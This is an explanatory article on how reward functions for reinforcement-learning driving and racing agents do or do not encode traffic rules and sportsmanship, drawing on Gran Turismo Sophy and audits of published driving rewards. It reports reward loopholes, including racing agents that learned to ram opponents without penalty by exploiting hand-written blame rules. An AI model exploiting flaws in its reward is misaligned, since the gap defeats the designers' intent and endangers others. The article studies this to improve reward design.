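# Encoding Sportsmanship and Other Driving Norms in Reward Functions

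## Rewards, driving norms and racing sportsmanship

Driving norms are shared expectations about how drivers should treat one another. Some appear in traffic law or the rule book of a racing series, but others are unwritten, such as letting a merging car in when the road is busy. Racers call their norms sportsmanship or racing etiquette, which includes leaving a rival room and not ramming them to win a corner. People learn these norms through instruction, experience and noticing when others get annoyed with them.

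Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. The formula for that score is called the reward function. A car trained this way has no incentive to follow a norm unless the norm affects the score or the designers impose it by other means. Researchers working on racing and on road driving share the problem of turning expectations that are partly unwritten and depend on the situation into something a training program can use.

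### How a driving agent learns

One example is Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI built for a PlayStation game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent acts ten times a second. At each step it receives the state, which consists of the car's velocity, the load and slip of its tyres, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. Its action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and the other for steering. The game then computes the next state, and the reward function converts the change in state into a single number. That number depends mainly on the distance gained along the track's centre line, about 5.6 metres per step at 200 km/h.

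The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. In this project one neural network holds the policy while others learn to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, and training shifts the policy towards the actions with the better predictions. What counts is the long-run total, or return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wurman and colleagues set γ to 0.9896. At ten steps a second, a reward loses half its weight in about 6.6 seconds, and a penalty arriving thirty seconds after a collision would count for about 4 per cent of its nominal size.

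Training looks only for the policy with the highest expected return. When Wurman and colleagues rewarded progress alone, an agent behind a fast opponent would learn to follow it round the track, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a pass. They had to add a separate reward for overtaking. More generally, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that a reward function ranks every possible policy, and that better optimisation does not help where this ranking differs from what the designer or others affected consider good driving.

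### Terms, weights and constraints

Driving involves several aims at once, and most designers add them up. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual terms into four groups and write the weighted sum as

R = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · traffic rules

The weights determine how much progress makes up for a contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns one point per metre of progress and loses fifty for any contact. A shove that gains sixty metres over the next few seconds leaves it ten points better off, so training will tend to favour shoving. If the penalty were five thousand, the agent might never attempt a pass. Road driving involves the same trade-off. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) notes that giving progress the lowest weight risks producing a car that stays parked. Abouelazm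 and colleagues found no intuitive guide to setting the weights by hand, and the best weights may change with the context or the manoeuvre.

The simplest safety term in a reward function is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a low-speed scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed at impact. Others penalize the agent whenever the time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed, drops below a threshold. These refinements account for severity and risk, but not for which driver created the danger.

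Under a constraint, more progress cannot compensate for exceeding a set limit on unwanted behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the designer defines a cost alongside the reward and training seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays under a fixed limit. Because the limit applies to an average, individual collisions can still happen, so some designers add a filter that checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. Li and colleagues consider such filters safer but more conservative.

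The line between a reward term and a constraint can blur in practice. One family of methods enforces the limit through a penalty whose weight is adjusted throughout training, much like a reward term that is tuned automatically. Ranking the objectives instead of weighting them is a middle course. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a strict ranking cannot handle objectives of equal importance, and they favour "rulebooks", in which designers specify priorities among rules without giving each rule a weight.

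None of this settles what the cost should measure. A cap on collisions counts the ones that other people caused.

### Other drivers

According to Li and colleagues, most road-driving studies train one car and treat everyone else as part of the environment. The alternative is multi-agent learning, in which each agent has its own reward and the next state depends on what all of them do. The best action for one agent then depends on how the others act. For example, whether a driver should move into a gap depends on whether the driver behind will lift off the throttle, and that driver may be waiting to see what the first one does.

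Wurman and colleagues note that in racing, unlike in chess or Go, one driver's poor choice can get another driver penalised. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent is following closely and has not allowed for this, it hits the human's car from behind and takes the penalty. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself, a method known as self-play, is badly prepared for this because its copies brake when it does. Good conduct therefore includes allowing for other drivers' mistakes, which a reward based only on the agent's own speed and position does not teach by itself.

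### Law, precedence and reasonableness

Some driving norms are easier to express as a formula than others, and written laws and regulations are the easiest. Road examples include speed limits and minimum following distances. In racing, *Appendix L* (2026) of the sporting code of the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the world governing body of motor sport, forbids more than one change of direction to defend a position and requires drivers to obey a speed limit in the pit lane. The FIA's *2026 F1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026) come close to being a reward function for pit-lane speed already, since a speed sensor is enough to apply their scale of penalties. During a race, a driver who exceeds the limit by less than 6 km/h receives a five-second penalty. An excess of 6 to 15 km/h leads to a drive through the pit lane, and anything above that leads to a ten-second stop.

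Reward functions encode traffic rules more loosely than the law does. Abouelazm and colleagues found no publication that strictly enforced speed limits; researchers penalized the agent according to how far it exceeded them. They also found no method that lets an agent relax one rule when several apply at once, as a human driver does when crossing a lane line to get around a broken-down van.

Conventions about who goes first are harder to encode. Where two lanes narrow to one, drivers take turns in many places but not in others, and Knox and colleagues list regional driving culture among the reasons why one reward function may not serve everywhere. In racing, a similar convention determines which car has a right to room in a corner. FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) give an overtaking car on the inside this right only if its front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror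 before and at the apex, the point where the cars come closest to the inside of the bend. A car overtaking on the outside must have its front axle ahead of the other car's at the apex, which is a stricter requirement.

These conventions were written down only recently. Formula 1 drivers asked for guidelines, according to an interview that the FIA published, and the first version appeared before the 2022 season. A meeting with drivers at the 2024 Qatar Grand Prix led to new wording on overtaking. The guidelines are still not binding. The FIA (2026) described the current set as "of no regulatory value" when releasing it, and some of the convention remains unwritten, known to the people who apply it.

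Judgments of reasonableness come only after the event. A police officer who attends a crash decides whether somebody drove carelessly, and a court may later decide whether a driver took reasonable care. In racing, human officials called stewards review incidents and decide on penalties. Under FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations* (2025), stewards choose whether to investigate, and they impose no penalty unless a driver was clearly "wholly or predominantly to blame". The FIA, the sport's governing body, stresses that stewards decide independently of it. For most of the roughly one hundred infringements on the FIA's list, they pick a penalty from a range.

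### One contact, several verdicts

Suppose two cars touch in a corner as the inside car tries to pass and the outside car defends. The game that Wurman and colleagues used flags the contact but doesn't indicate whether anyone deserved a penalty. Quite different events could have led to the same contact. The verdicts below are a reading of the 2026 guidelines, and stewards might differ.

| Before the touch | Contact flag | Probable verdict |
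|---|---|---|
| The inside car was level with the other's mirror in good time, under control, on a line it could hold | Yes | The inside car had a right to room, and the outside driver should have avoided the collision |
| The inside car braked very late from well behind and slid into the apex | Yes | The inside car had no right to room, and its driver is mainly to blame |
| The outside car braked sharply for a spinning car ahead, and the inside driver tried to avoid it but could not | Yes | Perhaps nobody is predominantly to blame, so no penalty |

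In the FIA penalty table, the penalty for causing a collision in a race starts at ten seconds, or five if there are mitigating circumstances. A very minor touch may bring no penalty. A collision that looks deliberate or reckless brings at least a ten-second stop or a time penalty above thirty seconds, and in very extreme cases disqualification or suspension from the next race. The stewards choose a penalty only after they have classified the incident, and the contact flag cannot provide that classification.

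A designer can compute the axle positions, since a simulator tracks them exactly. But under FIA guidance, stewards also consider things that are harder to compute, such as whether the overtaking car took a reasonable line, whether anyone tried to avoid the collision, and what the drivers could "reasonably see, know, or anticipate". Timing is also a problem, because a typical reward function takes in only one state, one action and the next state, which in Sophy's case covers a tenth of a second of racing. The cause of a collision often lies several seconds earlier, in a late lunge or a swerve under braking, and the harm to the other driver emerges over the seconds or laps afterwards. Designers can add recent history to the state or delay the penalty, but discounting shrinks a delayed penalty and the agent has more trouble linking it to the act.

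Whether a collision was avoidable is probably the hardest part to encode, because it depends on what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. A simulator could in principle replay the corner with earlier braking to test whether the cars still touch, but someone would still have to decide how early a reasonable driver would have braked.

### Ways in, and kinds of evidence

Designers have found several ways to build a norm into an agent. They can add a reward term that penalizes the agent for breaking it, or impose a hard constraint that rules out certain actions or policies regardless of their reward. They can also train a model on people's judgments, such as which of two recorded drives is better, and use the model's output as reward. They can choose training partners who make the norm matter, as Wurman and colleagues did when they mixed earlier agents with the game's slower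 built-in drivers. Finally, they can have people select among the finished policies after training. For Sophy, a committee reviewed scores and videos, and test drivers then raced against the candidates.

Studies of how well these methods work address different questions. An audit examines the reward formula. Knox and colleagues, for example, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, usually in correspondence with the researchers. An audit can show, before any car is trained, that a formula gives a higher score to a drive most people would think worse. Experiments that change one part of training and rerun it can show whether training would produce that drive, at least for the simulator and mix of opponents used.

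Simulations with formal rules can count violations exactly over many runs. However, the counts measure compliance with the researchers' own definition of a violation, so a low count is weak evidence of good manners if that definition is poor. Races judged by human stewards avoid this problem because the stewards hold the norm themselves, but such races are few and their drivers are experts. Studies that compare human and machine verdicts on recorded drives can cover far more incidents. They also show how much people agree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their judgments. But a model that judges recordings well may not drive well.

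Models fitted to human driving estimate how much weight people give to others on the road. These estimates assume that drivers roughly maximise some reward, and more than one reward can usually explain the same behaviour. They also describe what drivers do, which on a crowded motorway may fall short of what they expect from each other. Tests with cars on public roads are the most realistic, because they involve strangers, police and the risk of injury. They also make it hardest to learn how rewards affect driving, because companies seldom disclose their reward functions, and a commercial car's courtesy or rudeness may come from hand-written code instead.

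## What audits of published driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues published the main audit of driving rewards in 2023. They collected 19 papers, all those they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. Only one of the ten they examined closely thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. They applied eight "sanity checks". A failure on any of the first five points to a fault in the reward function, while a failure on any of the last three (redundant terms, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description) is only a warning.

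### Why driving rewards are hard to write

The first of the four reasons Knox and colleagues give is that many attributes of a drive matter, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. The designer has to quantify each of these and then combine them into one number. Even progress is hard to quantify. The obvious measure, the share of the route covered, gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops people halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

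Driving also has many stakeholders, from passengers and manufacturers to cyclists and residents, and the weight each deserves varies with the vehicle and the region. A third difficulty is that the field has no accepted way to tell which of two reward functions serves these people better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed a metric that compares a person's preferences among sets of recorded behaviour with the preferences a reward function implies. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

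Much of the value of a drive comes at its end, so an agent has trouble working out which of thousands of earlier actions contributed to it. This tempts designers to add intermediate rewards as hints.

### Hints about how to drive

Adding such hints is called reward shaping. The agent receives the true reward, which measures the outcomes people want, plus a shaping reward for behaviour that usually leads to them. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, considered two more arguable, and found none in the other four. The hints included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. Most of these are usually good advice, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

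There are safe ways to shape a reward. The best-known one gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough score of how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. When these shaping rewards are added up over a drive, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has zero potential, the total depends only on where the drive began, so shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Eight of the 13 papers with shaping were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its true reward or guaranteed that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged shaping. One of those two, by Jaritz and colleagues, described a racing agent that failed to take the best line because its reward kept it in the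 middle of the track.

### Crashing or staying parked

Another check is whether a reward function ranks two drives in the order people would agree on. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

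The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, can score a crash higher than staying parked. It gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts two points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that crashes at 60 km/h entirely in the wrong lane, halfway along a one-kilometre route, scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores zero.

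The remaining two reward functions ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would tolerate. Suppose a share p of trips finish and the rest end in a crash halfway. The reward function scores driving and staying parked equally when

G(parked) = p · G(finished) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. The value of p that solves this is the indifference point. A car that finishes a larger share of its trips scores better by driving than by staying put.

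One of the two came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, who trained a car to cross junctions where other traffic may be hidden from view. Their car lost 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing took four seconds and that a parked car stayed still until the 20-second time limit.

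| Trip | Cost of time | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 20 steps, −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 steps, −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 steps, −1 | none | −1 |

The equation becomes −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, roughly five finished crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car covers about 110 metres per collision, counting half a crossing for the crash itself. Under this reward function, a car that crashed every 150 metres would score higher than one that stayed parked.

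The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine at 1.02 km per collision. For a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes in the United States for drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. Even the LeTS-Drive one would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often, which puts the benchmark at very roughly 2,000 km per crash. By the same arithmetic, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10 to match the benchmark.

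These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. In the junction example, a discount factor of 0.99 per step raises 0.11 km only to about 0.14 km. The comparison is also slightly biased against the automated systems, because a simulator counts bumps that nobody would report to the police, and the paper by Jaritz and colleagues was about a racing game. Still, the gap of three orders of magnitude is much larger than these errors are likely to be.

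In practice, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the collision penalty is huge. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting training from a reasonably good policy, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. They did not test either idea.

The same calculation could in principle be run for a breach of manners such as cutting in, to find how many seconds it would have to save to be worthwhile. Police records provide a rough benchmark for the crash risk that society accepts, but there is no comparable record for cutting in.

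### Loopholes and missing terms

To look for loopholes, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a drive with undesirable behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two scores. If the worse drive scores higher, there is probably a loophole. A common example is an agent that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. They saw nothing so blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and patched the reward. They did count the racing agent's tendency to stay near the middle of the track as a loophole. Sophy's early tendency to follow a fast opponent instead of passing was a similarly mild case.

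All ten reward functions lacked at least one attribute on the audit's list, although the researchers admit that this judgment is highly subjective. Time, collisions and progress were the attributes most often present. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and the reward functions reprinted in the audit's appendix include few terms for road manners. None of the ten penalizes the car for making another driver brake, wait or swerve. The closest is one by Wang and colleagues, which rewards the car for keeping its distance from the nearest vehicle. Another, by Min and colleagues, gives half a point for every overtake and does not distinguish a considerate pass from a rude one unless the cars collide.

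### Trial and error

Researchers from eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues that they had written their reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads used during the tuning. The designer will also correct only the bad manners that appear in testing.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a toy problem. An agent on a small grid had to spend as much time as possible fed, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for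 each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

Over half of the participants (53 per cent) submitted rewards whose best policy was not the one they intended. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Under those rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because walking to the food risks thirst. Most participants (83 per cent) chose numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and far fewer talked about how the rewards would add up over time. The CARLA reward has much the same problem, because its progress points add up until a crash hardly matters.

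Almost everyone (97 per cent) added hints, although the available algorithms could learn without them. Some rewards also appeared to be tuned to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The layout of the grid mattered too. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards were valid, but only 47 per cent were when the two were as far apart as possible. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a similar problem in driving, where a fairly empty road with two human-driven vehicles exposed a flaw in a reward function and led the simulated car to crash. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already proposed, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treating a designed reward as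 evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and having the agent act cautiously elsewhere. A grid is very different from a motorway, but the participants had only four numbers to choose, which is much easier than writing a reward for driving.

### Outcomes and manner

Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", a rule they take from two standard textbooks. The rule is awkward to apply to sportsmanship and road manners, which are largely about how a driver achieves something, and this difficulty appears in their own classification of rewards. They classify a penalty for hesitating at a stop sign when it is the car's turn to go as shaping, though other drivers might regard this as a matter of manners. They could not decide whether a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane was also shaping, because some US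 states require this by law and others do not.

A natural reply is that effects on other road users are outcomes too. The audit lists people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists among those a drive affects. On this view, a designer need not reward a two-second following gap if the reward already penalizes the fright and hard braking that tailgating causes. This approach has the advantage of not penalizing harmless departures from the usual way of driving.

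The reply works less well when the outcome is hard to observe or rare. A simulator can record that the car in front braked, but it doesn't model the driver's fear. The main harm from tailgating is a crash, but tailgating usually doesn't cause one, so an agent might complete thousands of drives before it crashes. Other norms protect a general practice, and a single breach may harm nobody. For example, drivers can rely on stop signs only because most people obey them, even though running one at an empty junction may harm nobody. In racing, the overtaken driver loses the place whether or not the pass was fair.

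Knox and colleagues list obeying the law as an attribute and consider measuring it by the penalties incurred, such as fines and time lost to the police and courts. This turns a rule into an outcome, but it gives no weight to unenforced rules or to unwritten norms, which never carry a fine. Safe shaping does not help either, because it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If that policy is rude, adding a courtesy hint through shaping will not make it polite. A norm meant to change behaviour has to be in the true reward or in a constraint.

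*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) gives nearly the opposite advice, that designers should respond to loopholes by specifying how an outcome is to be reached. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for following distance by giving higher rewards for gaps that are more common in recorded human traffic. The car keeps a plausible gap without anyone having to measure fright. However, the reward favours the typical gap even where a careful driver would leave more, and it makes the recorded drivers' habits the standard.

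People may also agree less about manner than about results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems that use language models to write and revise rewards for simulated robots. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the trained robots, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. There were only two raters, however, and moving naturally is not the same as being considerate. The study also gives a reason not to rely on outcomes alone. In the walking and crawling tasks, nine trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural.

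The textbook advice seems right for hints such as staying in the centre of the lane, which only stand in for something else the designer wants. It is weaker for norms where people object to the breach itself. In those cases, how the car drives is part of the designer's goal, and it would be better to state that and give it an explicit weight than to add it as a hint.

### Putting a price on manners

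Knox and colleagues suggest setting such weights by expressing every attribute in money. The reward would then be the expected change in net profit across everyone affected, with non-financial effects priced at what people would pay for them. They knew of no driving research that had used money as its objective, but they were surprised by how much pricing work already existed. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60.

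This works quite well for danger. Suppose a passenger values time at $20 an hour (an invented figure). Saving 30 seconds by cutting in is then worth about 17 cents, which would justify cutting in only if doing so added less than about a one-in-70-million chance of killing someone.

The method is more doubtful for manners. By this method, if a driver would pay ten cents to avoid the annoyance of being cut off, the car should cut in every time and owes that driver nothing. Many people would still call this rude. What people will pay also depends on their wealth, so the same delay would count for more when it falls on a rich driver than on a poor one. The audit itself also has difficulties. Legal penalties include fines, lost time and even imprisonment, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Adding attributes together may also be wrong if, for instance, a trip counts as a success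 only when the car both arrives and avoids a collision.

### Whether practice has changed

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same practices. Nine of the papers it covered left out comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context. The reviewers found only one method for validating a reward function, the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, and they thought looking for loopholes by hand was impractical in something as complex as driving. They suggested that software that generates dangerous traffic situations might be a first step towards automating the search.

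Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. They list a collision term in 72 papers, a speed term in 59 and a penalty for straying from the lane centre or planned path in 38. Only seven papers had a term for traffic infractions such as running a red light. The less common terms that concern other road users mostly measure distance or the time left before a collision. The review mixes papers from before and after the audit, so it cannot show a trend, but it gives little sign that road manners had become a standard part of the reward. The papers are also difficult to compare because they used 95 different evaluation metrics between them.

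No audit as detailed as the one from 2023 seems to have appeared in 2026. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) still describe summing the objectives, with or without weights, as common practice. They propose ranking them instead, although someone must still decide where courtesy belongs in the ranking. Their agent estimates the range of possible returns for each objective separately. It first discards actions that are clearly worse on a higher-priority objective, then uses lower-priority objectives to choose among the rest. The comparison ignores small differences, because under a strict ranking the car might never move if staying still gave it slightly more clearance. In CARLA, the agent completed more drives and had fewer collisions than comparable agents without a ranking.

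Reward functions from 2026 vary in how closely they follow Knox and colleagues' recommendations. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps to the older pattern of summing progress, speed, a lane-centre penalty and a final reward or penalty. *CRAFT* (2026) is closer to the recommendations, with a dense reward for progress and rule-following kept separate from a sparse one for safety.

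Other designers now draw many of the weights at random so that simulated traffic includes drivers with different priorities. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), reaching a goal earns one point, and a collision subtracts a random amount between zero and three points, plus a penalty that rises with speed. Ignoring smaller terms, even the most cautious of these drivers could offset a slow crash by reaching about three goals. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would be a poor standard for a real car.

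Some published descriptions of rewards are also still incomplete, which can make it unclear whether a norm was in the reward at all. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) based its reward on an earlier system, Gigaflow, and did not penalise cars for running over stop lines. Its authors believed this matched the original but could not be sure, because the Gigaflow article made conflicting claims about it.

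## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalising unsporting collisions

The road-driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited mostly omitted manners. The team behind Gran Turismo Sophy had to include them because human stewards would judge the agent's racing. In July and October 2021, copies of the agent raced four of the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 game by Polyphony Digital. Wurman and colleagues published the final reward function, and the team has described the versions that failed.

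Stewards accept a small amount of unintentional contact, so an agent that avoided all contact would give away places needlessly. Their decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affects the cars in the next few moments. When they do give a penalty, the game forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track, so an agent that ignored contact would lose time.

### An earlier overtaking agent

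The project followed some joint research with the University of Zurich. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to pass the game's built-in drivers. In their experiments the reward at each step was

R = progress − c(W + C)v² + k · (ground gained on nearby cars)

Here v is the agent's speed, c and k are weights, W is 1 if the agent is touching a wall, and C is 1 if it is touching another car. W and C are otherwise 0. The agent first learned to drive fast alone and then to overtake. For one version, the researchers added a final stage that doubled c from 0.005 to 0.01, which resembles the gradual increase in the collision penalty that Knox and colleagues suggest. If v is in metres per second, the agent then loses about 31 points per step for touching a car at 200 km/h and earns about 5.6 for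 progress at that speed.

The test was to pass five built-in drivers on one track. Each version of the agent did this ten times, and an expert player did it twice. With the five cars starting 50 metres ahead, the agent with the doubled penalty passed them all sooner in its fastest run than the expert did in theirs, but it also hit more cars and walls.

Oddly, the penalty ignores the other car's speed, so it punishes brushing a car that is also doing 200 km/h as heavily as driving into a stationary one. It also ignores fault, and no steward assessed the passes. The study treats contact as a penalty to weigh against time, which is a reasonable starting point but falls well short of sportsmanship.

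### Timid, then too aggressive

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the first agents to race against Polyphony Digital's best drivers received a penalty for every collision. They were sometimes too cautious, braking when another car was near or giving way when one approached. Because the penalty applied whoever caused the collision, an agent could avoid penalties by keeping away from other cars, even where stewards would have blamed the other driver for a collision.

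To show this effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove round alone. This is much like the road car that learns never to move when the collision penalty is too large.

The obvious fix was to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The team looked into training a classifier to predict which driver, if any, was to blame for a collision, but they had too few labelled examples to train it. Instead they wrote rules by hand, based on the limited data they had and on conversations with stewards who judge esports races.

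The agents found loopholes in every version of these rules and learned to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. A likely explanation is that an agent is not penalised for a collision the rule excuses, and may gain a place from it. A rule can agree with the stewards about nearly all ordinary collisions and still excuse a few bad ones, and training will steer the agent towards those few. A trained classifier would probably also have made mistakes that an agent could learn to exploit.

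Just over a week before the July event, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when others tried to pass. According to the feedback, stewards would throw these agents out of the real event. In the remaining week, the researchers changed the reward to include a small penalty for any contact and larger penalties for the worst kinds, then trained a new batch of agents and tested them to pick the best.

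### The passing bonus and the three collision penalties

Four terms in the reward that Wurman and colleagues published concern other cars. For each opponent i, let dᵢ be the distance along the track's centre line from the agent to that opponent, counted as positive when the opponent is ahead, and let dᵢ′ be the same distance one step later. The passing bonus is

R(pass) = Σᵢ nᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

where nᵢ is 1 if the opponent is between 20 metres behind the agent and 40 metres ahead of it, either before or after the step, and 0 otherwise. The agent gains a point for every metre it makes up on a nearby car and loses one for every metre it gives back. Passing a car and then letting it back through earns nothing overall, so the agent cannot collect the bonus again and again by repeating the same pass. The losses also give it a reason to defend its position.

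For the collision penalties, let cᵢ be 1 when the agent is touching opponent i and 0 otherwise. The any-collision penalty is

R(any) = −maxᵢ cᵢ

which is −1 at every step in which the agent touches at least one car, regardless of fault. The rear-end penalty is

R(rear) = −Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ |v − vᵢ|²

where aᵢ is 1 if the opponent is in front, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the two cars. Running into the back of someone at a closing speed of 10 metres per second costs a hundred times as much as doing so at 1 metre per second. Wurman and colleagues singled out rear-end collisions because they were one of the commonest ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a penalty from the stewards. Finally, the unsporting-collision penalty is

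R(unsporting) = −maxᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is 1 in two situations. One is when the agent rear-ends or sideswipes an opponent on a straight. The other is when it is in a collision in a curve, unless an opponent ran into it from behind.

The designers weighted each term by hand for each track, then added the weighted terms to the rewards and penalties for solo driving. They used the unsporting-collision penalty only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, where the cars in the event could exceed 300 km/h. Avoiding collisions was especially hard to learn there, and raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid.

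These terms still don't reflect fault well. Suppose a rival brakes far too late, slides into a corner and hits the side of the agent's car. Stewards would probably blame the rival. At Sarthe the agent receives both the any-collision and the unsporting-collision penalties, because the rival hit it in a curve and not from behind. Wurman and colleagues call their approach conservative, and it does penalise the agent for some collisions that were not its fault. But penalising every contact closes the loopholes in the earlier rules.

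The collision penalties also don't cover bad driving that involves no contact. A swerve that forces a rival to brake incurs no penalty if the cars don't touch, and it may keep the agent from losing ground under the passing bonus. Yet aggressive blocking was one of the two complaints in the test before the July event. The penalties discourage blocking only to the extent that it risks a collision. Other researchers have written explicit blocking rules for simulated racing.

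In the article's *Peer Review File*, one referee complained that the manuscript spent many paragraphs on etiquette when it seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. Wurman and colleagues replied that some collisions are allowed, that the criteria are imprecise and depend on context, and that an agent penalised too heavily avoids passing and gives up its line to get out of opponents' way. The referee's complaint fits the reward formula, in which every etiquette term penalises contact, but the reply better describes the standard the stewards applied.

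### What a pass is worth

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights for a later agent with a similar reward. A worked example using these weights shows how the terms oppose each other, though its totals do not apply to the agents that raced in 2021. The passing bonus has a weight of 3, and the penalty for any contact has a weight of 6. A third term, with a weight of 0.5, penalises the square of the speed difference in any collision with another car, wherever the cars touch.

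Suppose the agent goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead. This gain of 20 metres earns a passing bonus of 3 × 20 = 60 points. If the cars touch for half a second during the pass, which is five steps at ten steps a second, the fixed penalty is 5 × 6 = 30 points. The table assumes that speeds are in metres per second and counts the speed penalty once, at the moment of impact. It leaves out discounting and the ordinary reward for progress.

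| What happens | Passing bonus | Contact penalty | Speed penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes without contact | +60 | 0 | 0 | +60 |
| Agent passes with half a second of contact, speed difference 2 m/s | +60 | −30 | −2 | +28 |
| Agent passes with half a second of contact, speed difference 10 m/s | +60 | −30 | −50 | −20 |
| Agent stays behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival passes the agent without contact | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

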